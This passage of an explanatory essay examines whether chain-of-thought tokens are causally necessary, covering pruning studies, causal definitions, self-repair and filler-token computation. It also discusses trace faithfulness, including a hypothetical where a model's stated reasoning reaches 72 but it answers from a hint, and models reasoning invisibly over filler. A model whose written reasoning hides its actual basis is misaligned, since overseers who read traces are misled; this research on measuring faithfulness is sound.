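The students were Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B. They learned from Llama-3.1-8B's traces on GSM8K and on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, and from Qwen2.5-7B's traces on GSM8K and MATH. Each training set had 3,800 to 6,714 examples.

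Singh and Hakkani-Tür compared greedy pruning with TokenSkip, surprisal, random deletion and H2O, which ranks a token by the total attention it receives from later positions. H2O's inventors designed it for removing entries from the KV cache, where later positions may already have copied a token's information. Singh and Hakkani-Tür deleted the token from the text, which also removes those copies, so their use of H2O was harsher than the intended one.

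Every method pruned the same traces to the same lengths. At every length, students learned best from the greedily pruned traces. TokenSkip's results improved as it kept more of the trace, but students still learned less from it than from greedy pruning. With surprisal and random deletion, accuracy dropped sharply under heavy pruning. With every method, though, students were more accurate after training than before.

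Using ANS instead of JOINT made Llama2-7B learn less, as mentioned earlier, and using Llama2-7B itself as the pruner did more harm still.

Zhao and colleagues ran a similar test without greedy pruning. They trained models on their own traces after pruning them to between 50% and 90% of their length. This table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with training on the complete traces:

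| Score | GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K, Mistral-7B | MATH-500, Qwen2.5-1.5B | MATH-500, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIST | −2.4 | −1.3 | +5.3 | +1.2 |
| TokenSkip | −4.3 | −2.1 | −4.1 | −2.3 |
| Surprisal | −29.2 | −39.5 | −14.1 | −14.1 |
| H2O | −45.2 | −32.6 | −6.7 | −6.6 |

Deleting predictable tokens greatly reduced performance, especially on GSM8K. Both studies therefore give good reason to doubt that a student can do without a token just because it is predictable.

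### What a student's success can show

Singh and Hakkani-Tür's student models also improved after training on randomly pruned traces, but this doesn't show that a random 30% of a trace did nothing. It is more informative that greedily pruned traces train students better than traces of equal length pruned by the other methods, so JOINT seems to be good at keeping what a student needs.

But the student never repeats the teacher's computation. Suppose Qwen2.5-7B did part of the addition at "she" and used the result when it wrote 72. Greedy pruning deletes "she", and Llama2-7B trains on what is left, which still contains "48 + 24 = 72". The student would train on the same text if Qwen2.5-7B had done nothing at "she", so we can't infer from the student's accuracy which happened.

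A model could plausibly store something useful at such a word. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Analyzing Performance-Critical Tokens in Large Language Models*, studied worked examples in a prompt and found that removing access to the hidden states at common function words and formatting tokens hurt performance more than removing access to those at content words. The function words' hidden states seemed to collect information from the content words. The models were given this text, so the same may not hold for the traces they write.

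The students also had fairly little to reconstruct from the pruned traces in Singh and Hakkani-Tür's study. A language model evaluated a sample of traces from which greedy pruning had removed 30% of the tokens, and rated the main quantities and equations as intact in 94.5% of them. The rest had minor omissions, such as missing units. Pruning mostly affected punctuation and function words. Llama2-7B also learned to write in the shortened style, averaging 134 tokens per problem after training on these traces, compared with 189 after training on complete ones.

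Training can also teach a model to do without text that it used to rely on. In *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation*, a teacher assigns probabilities to the possible answers using its complete trace. A student with the same architecture learns to match those probabilities from only the beginning of the trace. After this training, cutting traces short reduces accuracy much less than before. The teacher's answers may have depended heavily on the missing text, and the student has learned to compensate for its absence.

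How well a student compensates for missing steps depends on what it can already do. In *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training*, Hwang, Yun and colleagues (2026) trained models on only the first and last parts of long traces. With a training set of 1,000 traces, this beat training on complete traces only if the model already scored above roughly 60 to 65 on tests of general knowledge. The researchers think weaker models can't fill in the missing steps. If that's right, one student can need steps that another can do without, even though the teacher's use of them was the same.

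A student may even do better without text that the teacher needed. Qwen2.5-32B averaged 75.2% on three benchmarks after training on only the beginning and end of each trace, and 73.5% after training on complete traces. This difference is small, and most of it comes from four more correct attempts out of 90 on AIME 2024. Such gains are still plausible. *Efficient Long CoT Reasoning in Small Language Models* (2025) argues that redundant steps make long traces harder for small models to learn from. A student that sees the right method straight away has less to learn, even if the teacher needed a failed attempt to find it.

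Poor results are hard to interpret too. Hwang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 paraphrase traces to about half their length, with instructions to keep every essential step. Qwen2.5-32B averaged 60.1% after training on the paraphrases, compared with 70.9% after training on randomly chosen steps from the original traces. The researchers suggest that paraphrasing disrupted the wording and structure of the reasoning.

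So a student's accuracy depends on how its training text is written as well as on the information in it. Surprisal pruning may do badly partly because students trained on the pruned text learn to write equations with digits missing. That would be a serious flaw in a compression method, but it wouldn't show that the teacher used those digits.

### What "functionally necessary" can mean

Singh and Hakkani-Tür warn against reading their ranks as a causal account of what happens inside the model. They say the ranks measure how sensitive the likelihood is to deleting a token. But they later write that greedy pruning reveals which parts of the reasoning are "functionally necessary for producing correct answers".

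The two statements are compatible if "functionally necessary" means that the pruner's likelihood would fall noticeably without those parts. They probably mean this, since they also use "functional importance" for a token's effect on likelihood and contrast it with "mechanistic faithfulness". Their experiments support a claim of that kind.

Taken literally, the second statement goes too far. The researchers computed the likelihood of an answer the teacher had already given, and then trained other models. They didn't have the teacher produce new answers from its pruned traces. JOINT may also keep a token because the next few words would be less likely without it, even if the answer would be just as probable. And if the remaining tokens keep the answer probable, they are roughly sufficient for it, but they may not be necessary, because another selection might have worked equally well.

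The literal reading is also about the tokens that are kept. Even if the model needed all of those tokens, it might also have used the deleted ones.

### Removing the middle of a trace

A more direct test is to delete part of a trace and have the model answer from the rest, without further training. *Less is Not Worse* describes lesion studies of this kind, which found that the middle of a trace is usually the most redundant part and that the beginning and end are crucial for an accurate answer.

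Hwang and colleagues did such a test with s1.1-32B, a reasoning model, on 100 graduate-level science questions from the GPQA-Diamond benchmark. The model first wrote a complete reasoning trace for each question. The researchers then removed increasing shares of the tokens, starting at 10%, from the beginning, middle or end of the trace and had the model write its answer again. Removing the middle consistently changed the wording least, compared with the answer from the complete trace.

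They also measured how probable the original answer remained when a model without reasoning training rewrote one part of the trace. The answer's perplexity was 1.54 with the original trace, 1.56 with a new beginning, 1.52 with a new middle and 1.58 with a new end. These differences are consistent with the earlier result, but they are too small to be strong evidence.

Removing the middle 75% of the reasoning trace just before the model answered barely changed average scores on three benchmarks. Qwen3-8B, which the researchers had trained on reasoning traces, averaged 65.76% with the shortened trace and 65.78% with the complete one. Qwen2.5-32B averaged 74.16% and 74.20%, respectively.

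When removing three quarters of a trace has so little effect, the remaining part probably already contains the answer. Hwang and colleagues had three language models label individual steps in two sets of training traces. Among the last twelve steps of each trace, 28% to 30% stated a conclusion, compared with 1% to 2% in the middle.

The middle contained the largest share of deduction, 54% of the steps in one set and 39% in the other. It also contained a lot of backtracking, so the researchers suspect that much of this deduction was exploration that the model later revised or abandoned. They add that the labels can't show whether any given step was redundant.

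Some deduction steps may be removable because the trace still contains a conclusion they helped produce. Suppose the model finishes the clips trace, and we then cut "48/2 = 24" but leave "48 + 24 = 72". The model can still read the answer, 72, from the remaining equation. But the division was in its context when it wrote that equation, and it may have taken the 24 from there.

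## What would it mean for a reasoning token to be causally necessary?

Greedy pruning is a causal experiment, since it deletes tokens and measures the result. Singh and Hakkani-Tür write that their ranks capture an "interventional notion of likelihood sensitivity". But one can ask several causal questions about a token, and deleting it from a finished text answers only one of them.

*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) separates three levels at which to look for causes: the model's internal representations, the traces it might have written, and one existing trace. The same token can have a different effect on the answer at each level.

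### Three effects of the same token

Write $R$ for the trace, $r_i$ for its $i$th token, $R_{<i}$ for everything before that token and $R_{-i}$ for the whole trace without it. As before, $Q$ is the question and $A$ is the answer the model gave. The fixed-text effect is

$$E_i^{\text{fixed}} = P(A \mid Q, R) - P(A \mid Q, R_{-i})$$

Teacher forcing gives both probabilities, as in the earlier example of deleting "she" and scoring 72 with the later words unchanged.

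For the total effect, the model writes everything after the token afresh:

$$E_i^{\text{total}} = P(A \mid Q, R_{<i}, r_i) - P(A \mid Q, R_{<i}, r')$$

Here $r'$ is a replacement token. Each probability is an average over the continuations $S$ that the model might write:

$$P(A \mid Q, R_{<i}, r) = \sum_S P(S \mid Q, R_{<i}, r)\, P(A \mid Q, R_{<i}, r, S)$$

Nobody can add up all the continuations, so in practice researchers sample some and count the answers.

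We have to replace "she" with something else, such as "Natalia", rather than just delete it. If we cut the clips trace off just before "she" and let the model continue, it may well write "she" again. The effect may depend on which replacement we choose.

The state effect leaves the text alone and changes only the hidden states at the token's position:

$$E_i^{\text{state}} = P(A \mid Q, R) - P(A \mid Q, R;\ h_i \leftarrow \tilde{h}_i)$$

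Here $h_i$ stands for those hidden states and $\tilde{h}_i$ for substitutes, such as zeros or the hidden states from another run. The text still contains "she", but what the model had computed there is no longer available to later positions. The choice of substitute matters here too, because zeros might disrupt the model simply because they never occur in normal use. Zhao and colleagues set a token's hidden states to zero, so their necessity score measures a state effect.

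Greedy pruning measures fixed-text effects. Under ANS, which counts only the answer's likelihood, the first round measures each token's fixed-text effect on the answer's log-likelihood. Later rounds do the same for a trace already missing some tokens.

The JOINT score also includes the token's own surprisal and the effect of deleting it on the rest of the trace, so an early rank doesn't even guarantee a small fixed-text effect on the answer. Suppose a token has a surprisal of 4 nats, and deleting it lowers the log-probability of the later trace by 0.5 and that of the answer by 1. JOINT rises by 2.5, so the token is likely to be deleted early, even though deleting it reduces the answer's probability to 37% of what it was.

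Neither objective has the model generate new text, so greedy pruning can't measure total effects. The method also doesn't change hidden states while keeping the text the same.

### Which outcome, and in which run?

Whether a token was necessary also depends on which outcome we consider. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, discusses an engineer who switches a train from the left-hand track to the right-hand one. The tracks join again further on, so the train arrives either way. In the simplest causal model, flipping the switch determined the route but didn't cause the arrival. Similarly, a "Wait" that prompts the model to check a correct result may be necessary for the check but not for the answer.

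Total effects are averages over many runs, so they can be zero even when a change would alter the outcome of a particular run. In an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, you bet on heads, the coin comes up heads and you win a dollar. Bets on heads and bets on tails each win half the time, so changing the bet has no effect on how often people win, but on this toss a bet on tails would have lost. Pearl points out in *Probabilities of causation* that a bookie who ignored the bets and paid out at random would produce the same winning rates, so even a controlled experiment on those rates could not distinguish the two cases.

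In a language model, the random draws that select each token correspond to the coin. Replacing a token might make some correct answers wrong and an equal number of wrong answers correct. The total effect would then be zero, even though the replacement changed whether the answer was correct in many individual runs.

### But-for causes and the two 24s

A reasoning token is causally necessary if the model would not have produced the same output without it. Lawyers often use the same test for causation. The test can miss a cause when a trace states the same thing twice, because either statement may be enough to produce the output.

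Suppose we cut the last sentence of the clips trace, because it contains the answer, and have the model answer straight after "So she sold 24 clips in May." We treat each 24 as one token and delete one, the other or both. Here are some invented results:

| Trace the model reads | Probability of 72 |
|---|---|
| Both 24s present | 0.95 |
| First 24 deleted | 0.94 |
| Second 24 deleted | 0.93 |
| Both 24s deleted | 0.20 |

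If we count the answer as unchanged while 72 has more than half of the probability, neither 24 is necessary on its own, but the pair is, because deleting both lowers the probability of 72 to 0.20. The answer is overdetermined, since either 24 alone is enough for it as long as the other text is there.

Greedy pruning under ANS would delete the first 24, since that leaves 0.94 instead of 0.93. In the next round, deleting the second 24 would lower that value by 0.74, so the second would probably stay to the end.

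### Probabilities of necessity and sufficiency

Pearl's definitions put numbers on this. Let $X$ mean that the token is present and $Y$ that the model answers 72. $Y_{x'}$ is what would have happened without the token and $Y_x$ what would have happened with it. The probabilities of necessity (PN) and sufficiency (PS) are

$$\text{PN} = P(Y_{x'} = \text{false} \mid X = \text{true},\, Y = \text{true})$$

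$$\text{PS} = P(Y_x = \text{true} \mid X = \text{false},\, Y = \text{false})$$

For runs where the token was present and the model correctly answered 72, the probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that the model would have answered differently without the token. For runs where the token was absent and the model answered incorrectly, the probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that adding the token would have produced the right answer.

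PN can be 0 even when PS is 1. In Pearl's example, a captain orders two accurate riflemen to shoot a prisoner. Neither shot was necessary, because the other would have killed him anyway, so PN is 0 for each rifleman. But if there had been no order and one of them had fired regardless, the prisoner would have died, so PS is 1. Pearl explains that PN emphasises whether other processes could sustain the effect, while PS measures whether the cause can produce it. A token can therefore have a low PN because something else in the trace could sustain the same effect.

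To calculate both from the clips numbers, we need two assumptions. One is that nothing else influences both whether the token is present and what the model answers, which holds when an experimenter decides what to delete. The other, monotonicity, is that adding a 24 never turns a right answer into a wrong one. If $p_1$ is the probability of 72 with the token and $p_0$ the probability without it, then

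$$\text{PN} = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}, \qquad \text{PS} = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{1 - p_0}$$

| Comparison | $p_1$ | $p_0$ | PN | PS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 24, with the second present | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| First 24, with the second deleted | 0.93 | 0.20 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Both 24s together | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.94 |

The first 24 goes from almost never necessary to usually necessary when we delete the second, even though the first itself hasn't changed. The PN figures don't depend much on monotonicity. Without that assumption, Pearl's bounds put PN between 0.01 and 0.06 for the first 24 with the second present, and between 0.79 and 0.84 for the pair. The bounds on PS are much wider, from 0.17 to 1 for the first 24 with the second present.

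*Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) adapts these definitions to reasoning traces. It defines sufficiency for a whole chain of steps, and necessity for a single step by comparing it with an alternative step in the same place. In our example, testing each statement of 24 separately in this way could show that neither is necessary, even though deleting both would lose the answer.

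### Was the first 24 a cause all the same?

Imagine two arsonists who each drop a lit match in a dry forest, where either match would burn down the whole forest. On the but-for test, neither arsonist caused the fire, which is hard to accept. Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, use this example to introduce a broader notion, actual causation. Roughly, an event is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

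1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. There is some contingency, meaning a setting of other variables, under which the outcome depends on the event. The contingency must not prevent the outcome while the event is in place.
3. The cause contains nothing superfluous. Dropping a match and sneezing is not a cause, because dropping the match is enough.

For the first arsonist, the contingency is that the second arsonist never dropped his match. The fire then depends on the first match, so the first match was an actual cause. By the same argument, the second match was too. Similarly, the first 24 is an actual cause of the answer, because the answer depends on it once the second 24 is removed.

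This definition can count too many things as causes. In Halpern's example, A wins a three-candidate election with 17 votes to B's 2 and C's 0. If eight of A's supporters had voted for C, A would have led C by nine votes to eight, and one of B's supporters could have forced a tie by switching to C. On the earlier definitions, B's supporters therefore helped cause A's victory. The same problem probably arises with reasoning traces, because almost any remaining word could affect the answer once enough of the trace is deleted.

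Halpern therefore allows only contingencies that hold other variables at the values they actually had. We can no longer imagine the second 24 missing, so neither 24 is a cause by itself. The pair is the cause, and each 24 is part of it. When we delete tokens from a fixed text, then, a token is part of a cause if it belongs to a group of tokens whose joint deletion changes the answer, but deleting any smaller part of the group does not.

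Halpern claims that this definition is useful, not that it has been proved right. The two definitions agree that both 24s contributed, which is the main point here. If "she" makes no difference with both 24s present, with one or with neither, then on this evidence it contributed nothing. So showing that a token did nothing takes much more than showing that it wasn't necessary. Even for fixed-text effects, one would have to delete it alongside other tokens, and a 250-token trace has about $10^{75}$ combinations of other tokens to delete.

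### A used number and a spare one

Deleting tokens can also fail to distinguish a number the model used from one that was only available as a backup. Pearl describes a light that comes on when either of two switches is on. Turning on switch 1 also disconnects switch 2. If both are on, the current comes only through switch 1, but nobody could discover this by flipping the switches and watching the light.

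The model might likewise combine information from both 24s, or it might read the second and use the first only when the second is missing. Either mechanism could produce the four probabilities in our example. If the model read only the second 24, the first played no part in the final step. But the model could have copied the second 24 from the first earlier, and that influence would count towards the first 24's total effect.

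Halpern's solution is to add variables that describe the mechanism. In his example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and shatters it. If Suzy hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle instead, so her throw fails the but-for test. Halpern adds a variable for whether Billy's rock hits the bottle and holds it at its actual value, which is that the rock doesn't hit. With that variable fixed, the bottle would survive without Suzy's throw, so her throw is a cause, but no similar argument makes Billy's throw a cause.

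For a transformer, the extra variable could be the information that the answer's position reads from the first 24. If that position read nothing from the first 24 in the original run, we would keep the connection blocked, delete the second 24 and see whether the model still answers 72. If it doesn't, the second 24 was a cause in the same way as Suzy's throw. This experiment requires access to the model's attention or hidden states as well as its text.

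### Sharing the credit

A different approach is to divide the effect among the tokens. Gao (2023), in *Shapley value attribution in chain of thought*, suggests this because a model may take a vote among several copies of a value. Changing any one copy then has little effect, even though the model is using them all. A token's Shapley value, a measure from game theory, is the average effect of adding it when the tokens are added one at a time in every possible order, so three copies with equal votes would each get a third of the credit.

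In the clips example there are only two orders. If the first 24 comes first, it raises the probability of 72 from 0.20 to 0.93. If it comes second, it raises it from 0.94 to 0.95. So

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.93 - 0.20) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.95 - 0.94) = 0.37$$

$$\phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.94 - 0.20) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.95 - 0.93) = 0.38$$

The two values add up to 0.75, the whole effect of the pair. They describe the pair much more fairly than greedy pruning does, but they don't distinguish necessity from sufficiency. If the model instead needed both 24s, so that the probability was 0.95 with both and 0.20 with one or neither, the Shapley values would be 0.375 each. These are almost the same as before, although each 24 would now be necessary.

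Gao calculated Shapley values for the numbers in an example trace, replacing digits with underscores. The credit was spread more widely in more capable models. The spread was about equivalent to an equal split among 2.2 earlier numbers for text-davinci-001, an early OpenAI model, and among 3.1 for GPT-4. This is consistent with stronger models relying more on redundant information, in which case single deletions would understate more of what they use. But this was only one example, so it is weak evidence of a trend.

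The number of subsets to test also doubles with every extra token. Thirty tokens have about a billion subsets, so for longer traces one has to estimate the Shapley values from a sample of them. Gao adds that underscores are unusual input that might change the model's behaviour, and that Shapley values needn't match the flow of information inside the model. A reader of the post objected that the method treats order as irrelevant, though it matters in language. The tokens do keep their places in the text, since only the order of restoring them varies. Still, some combinations restore a late number but leave the earlier numbers it came from blank, and the model would never have written such a text.

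Wei and colleagues' method, AttriCoT, needs much less computation. It deletes one unit of the text at a time, such as a sentence, and records how the log probability of each later unit changes. It then uses a linear model in which each earlier unit makes a fixed contribution to each later one. This assumes that contributions add up, which is false for the two 24s. Based on the single deletions, a linear model would predict a probability of about 0.92 with both deleted, but the true probability is 0.20.

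A second version of the method also deletes randomly chosen pairs, as many as there are units. With 50 units there are 1,225 pairs, so any particular pair has about a 4% chance of being tested. Wei and colleagues mention that Boolean functions could replace the linear model, and "either 24 is enough" is one such function. Still, the linear scores matched the behaviour of four reasoning models better than competing methods did, so the simplification may do little harm on average, but it is a bigger problem when judging whether one particular token had no effect.

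### What a faithful trace requires

Necessity also comes up when researchers ask whether a trace as a whole is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, argue that the information that determines the answer should travel from the question through the trace, with no shortcut from the question straight to the answer. They require three properties, for which they also develop metrics:

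- **Sufficiency:** the trace leaves little uncertainty about the answer, so $H(A \mid R)$ is low.
- **Completeness:** once we know the trace, the question tells us almost nothing more about the answer, so $I(Q; A \mid R) \approx 0$.
- **Necessity:** the answer depends causally on the trace, so changing the trace changes the answer.

Here $H$ is entropy and $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Sufficiency and completeness describe the information in the trace, while necessity describes how the model uses it. Jia and colleagues stress that reading transcripts is not enough to establish necessity.

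A trace can be sufficient but unnecessary, as when the model gets 72 straight from the question and writes out the clips trace anyway.

A trace can also be necessary without being sufficient or complete. Suppose the trace is only "Natalia sold 24 clips in May." The model's answer might depend on that 24, but the model still has to take the 48 from the question.

A trace can also be complete without having either of the other properties. If the model answers at random, nothing predicts the answer, so the question adds no information about it beyond what the trace provides.

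Jia and colleagues describe the three properties as logically independent, but this isn't quite right if we take the formulas literally. Since

$$I(Q; A \mid R) = H(A \mid R) - H(A \mid Q, R) \le H(A \mid R)$$

a trace that leaves no uncertainty about the answer is automatically complete. In practice the two can still come apart, because the researchers measure sufficiency with a different model from the one that wrote the trace. Suppose the question mentions that a professor guessed 60, and the model works its way to 72 in the trace but then answers 60. The other model might read the trace and confidently predict 72, even though the actual answer came from the hint.

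All three properties belong to the trace as a whole, and necessity in particular doesn't carry over to its individual tokens. In the clips example, the answer depends on the trace, since deleting both 24s makes the answer wrong, but deleting any single token wouldn't show this. A trace could therefore be necessary and faithful even if each of its tokens looked expendable when tested alone.

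## How can a token that costs nothing to delete still have been used?

Deleting a token from a trace shows how well the model does in a new run without it. In that run, the model may reach the answer by a route it didn't take originally, so its success doesn't show that the original run made no use of the token. Similarly, a commuter who takes the train every morning could probably get to work by bus if the line closed, but that wouldn't mean she hadn't been using the train.

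### The rest of the text still contains the result

Suppose a model works out that a theatre ticket costs £18 and, a few sentences later, writes "So four tickets at £18 cost £72." As with the two 24s in the clips trace, deleting the first 18 barely lowers the likelihood because the second is still there, even if the model copied the second from the first.

Deleting both copies together would reveal this, but the second copy is harder to find when it's worded differently. A trace could give the price as "eighteen pounds" or "half of £36". The model can also get the price by dividing the £72 total by four. A search for repeated tokens would miss all of these.

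### The model works the result out again

Now suppose the price appears only once, and the question mentions that a ticket costs half as much as a £36 meal. If we delete the 18, the model can halve 36 at a later position and still assign 72 a high probability. In the original run, it may have used the 18 instead.

How often a model can answer correctly without a reasoning trace depends on the question. Lanham and colleagues compared one model's accuracy with and without a trace. On easy school science questions, it scored 96% either way. On algebra word problems, it scored 28% without a trace and 43% with one. So on the science questions we could usually delete the whole trace without changing the answer, even if the model uses the trace when it has one.

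Newer models can work out much more without writing out the steps. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) had models multiply two four-digit numbers and answer at once. Google's Gemini 3 Flash got 96% of the answers right, and Claude Opus 4.5 got 72%. If such a model wrote out its partial products and we deleted one, the model might well recompute it. So as models get better at mental arithmetic, we learn less about their traces from a deletion that leaves the answer unchanged.

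### The later text keeps what the token led to

Scoring a fixed text hides steering, as explained earlier, and the gap can be very large. Imagine a geometry trace in which the first method fails. The model then writes "Alternatively", tries similar triangles and gets the right answer. Here are some invented numbers:

| What we do | With "Alternatively" | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Score the answer after the finished trace | 0.97 | 0.97 |
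| Let the model write the rest again, and count right answers | 0.60 | 0.10 |

In the second row, "without it" means the model writes "Therefore" at that point instead. The total effect is 0.5, but the fixed-text effect is zero because the similar triangles stay in the finished trace.

### Other parts of the network make up for the loss

Researchers often remove part of a language model, such as a layer or an attention head, to see what it does. They have repeatedly found that later parts of the model then change their behaviour and reduce the damage, an effect they call self-repair.

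In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they replaced one layer's output with that layer's output on a different prompt. They then measured how much every other layer contributed to the predicted word's logit, which is the score the model gives that word before converting scores into probabilities.

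In the researchers' main example, replacing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. They named this effect after the Hydra, which grew new heads when someone cut one off. Some later layers that normally lower the logit of the predicted word also lowered it less. Both effects were strongest in the middle of the network, where together they restored about 70% of the lost logit.

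The paper illustrates an extreme case with a toy model whose output is the sum of two parts, $x$ and $f$. Normally $x$ copies the input $u$ and $f$ is zero, but if $x$ takes any other value, $f$ becomes $u$. In a normal run, $x$ therefore supplies the whole output, yet removing it by setting it to zero leaves the output unchanged because $f$ then supplies $u$.

Self-repair in real models is messier. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads from several families of models while the models read ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct contribution to it. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has compensated for the other 0.3. They found self-repair in many heads in the later layers.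 The amount varied greatly between tokens, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

Part of the repair happens without a backup mechanism. Before a transformer computes its final logits, it divides the hidden state vector by a number proportional to the vector's length. Removing a head's contribution usually makes the vector shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number, which scales up the remaining contributions. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this accounts for possibly 30% of the self-repair they measured.

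*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) uses a well-studied example from GPT-2 Small. After "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", three attention heads help the model write "Mary". The logit for "Mary" is normally 2.57 higher than the logit for "John", and removing all three heads changes this gap by only 0.28 because eight other heads compensate. Removing all eleven heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

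Gong and colleagues prove that tests on the intact model can't always distinguish an idle backup from a part that does nothing. They instead remove each head twice, once with the three main heads in place and once without them, and look for heads whose removal has a larger effect the second time. This method ranked a backup above an unrelated head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model.

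Greedy pruning does something similar with tokens. It ranks them again after every deletion, so deleting a backup can reduce the likelihood more later in the process. But the new rankings don't include the tokens it has already deleted.

### Were the backups idle?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the parts of a model that seem to compensate when another part is removed were already active. Suppose one part adds 5 to the right answer's logit and another, which responds to the first, subtracts 2, for a total of 3. If we remove the first part, the second stops subtracting, so the total falls to 0. The logit has dropped by only 3 although the first part contributed 5, so it looks as if something made up the difference.

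To test this, the researchers had four open models judge whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the effect on the verdict. Instead of just removing this signal, they changed it by degrees. They write $\lambda = 1$ for its normal value, $0$ for no signal and $-1$ for the signal that the opposite kind of statement would produce. The contribution of another part $r$ to the verdict then roughly followed a straight line:

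$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

A backup that switched on only after a loss would stay flat and then jump. Of the 81 later parts tested, 68 had a slope $\gamma_r$ reliably different from zero. 52 of these slopes were negative, which means those parts worked against the main signal in normal use. In the GPT-2 circuit for names like "Mary" and "John", seven of the ten heads that the method could reach also followed a sloped line, all with negative slopes.

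The lines are good evidence that much of what looks like self-repair happens because a component that had been counteracting the removed part stops doing so. They don't rule out idle backups, since some of the heads and neurons didn't fit the pattern. The disagreement matters less here because, on both accounts, the part the researchers removed had been doing more than the effect of removing it suggested.

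All four studies removed parts of the network, not tokens from a reasoning trace. Still, the layers that compensated also process reasoning traces. If someone sets the hidden states at "she" to zero, later layers could compensate similarly, and the small effect would then understate how much the model had used those states.

### Many positions share the storage

Deleting a token can seem to have little effect even if nothing compensates for its loss. Suppose a model stores a number at ten positions, and the position that produces the answer adds up what it reads from each. Each stored copy raises the right answer's logit by 0.6 relative to its only rival. With all ten copies, the right answer leads by 6, and its probability is $1/(1+e^{-6})$, or 0.998.

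| Positions removed | Lead in logits | Probability | Change in log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 0.998 | 0 |
| 1 | 5.4 | 0.996 | −0.002 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 0.953 | −0.046 |
| 10 | 0.0 | 0.500 | −0.691 |

Removing any one position lowers the log-likelihood by 0.002, so all ten would look expendable. Ten such losses add up to 0.02, but removing all ten positions lowers the log-likelihood by 0.69. Although the positions contribute equally and independently to the lead, their individual losses don't add up to the total because a probability close to 1 barely changes when the lead shrinks slightly.

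This problem especially affects likelihood-based rankings, because a trace that ends by stating its result usually makes the answer almost certain. Measuring the lead in logits would show each position's full tenth of the total, but it would not help with recomputation or restated results.

### Early tests with dots

Filler tokens are the clearest evidence that models can use tokens like this. A row of dots has no meaning and is the same for every question, so if it improves a model's answers, the improvement can't come from its content.

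Lanham and colleagues got no improvement from dots in 2023. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* later trained small transformers on a task that suits parallel computation. The model is given a list of digit pairs and has to determine whether any three of them add up to zero in both places, ignoring tens. For example, 10, 73 and 27 do, because 1 + 7 + 2 = 10 and 0 + 3 + 7 = 10. A model with 34 million parameters solved the task perfectly with dots, but the same kind of model failed without them, even after five times as many training steps.

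In the paper's account of how the dots could help, one layer adds two of the inputs at each dot, and the next layer checks for a third input that completes the triple. The dot for 10 and 73 would check for 27, the dot for 10 and 27 would check for 73, and the dot for 73 and 27 would check for 10. If the trained network works this way, three different dots detect the same triple. Deleting any one of them would leave the other two, so each would look expendable even though it had detected the triple.

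The models learned to use dots only when their training data also contained written solutions that listed the sums of pairs in this parallel way. Solutions in which each step depended on the last, as in ordinary reasoning, weren't enough. So there was little reason to expect a chatbot to learn the skill by itself.

### Larger models use filler without special training

More recent models did learn to do this. Brauer and colleagues cite earlier tests in which 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on questions that link three facts from 18% to 34%. Baherwani and colleagues tested counting from 1 to 100 on thirteen models, with ten worked examples in the prompt and no written reasoning. The table shows five of these models' accuracy on nested arithmetic and four-digit multiplication.

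| Model | Arithmetic, no filler | Arithmetic, filler | Multiplication, no filler | Multiplication, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 57.0% | 71.8% | 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | 61.7% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | 32.7% | 70.6% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% | 9.7% | 69.6% | 69.2% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% | 13.4% | 42.2% | 39.2% |

The gains depend on the model, the task and the filler, and some models show none. Qwen3-235B gained nothing from counting as filler on this task, but every kind of filler that the researchers tried helped it count the variables in a piece of code.

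Higher accuracy doesn't prove that a model computes anything over the filler. In one multiplication experiment, this time without worked examples, counting raised Qwen3-235B's accuracy from 57.3% to 60.9%. When the researchers blocked the filler positions from attending to anything before them, including the question, accuracy was still 60.7%. The model can't have worked on the question at positions that had no access to it, so the filler must have helped in some other way, perhaps by changing how the model spread its attention.

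### What the dots held in DeepSeek V3

Brauer and colleagues have more direct evidence. One of their tasks asks for a fact plus a number, such as the age at which Mozart died plus 93. DeepSeek V3 got 54% of these questions right without filler and about 72% with 100 to 500 filler tokens. Filler placed before the question didn't help, as one would expect if the model uses the filler to work on the question.

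Adding filler also changed the attention patterns. The position that writes the answer directed up to 15.8% of its attention to the question without filler, but 3–4% at the same layer with it. With 100 dots, 18% went to the filler. Most of the answer position's remaining attention went to the instructions and worked examples in both cases. The dots attended to the question and to one another.

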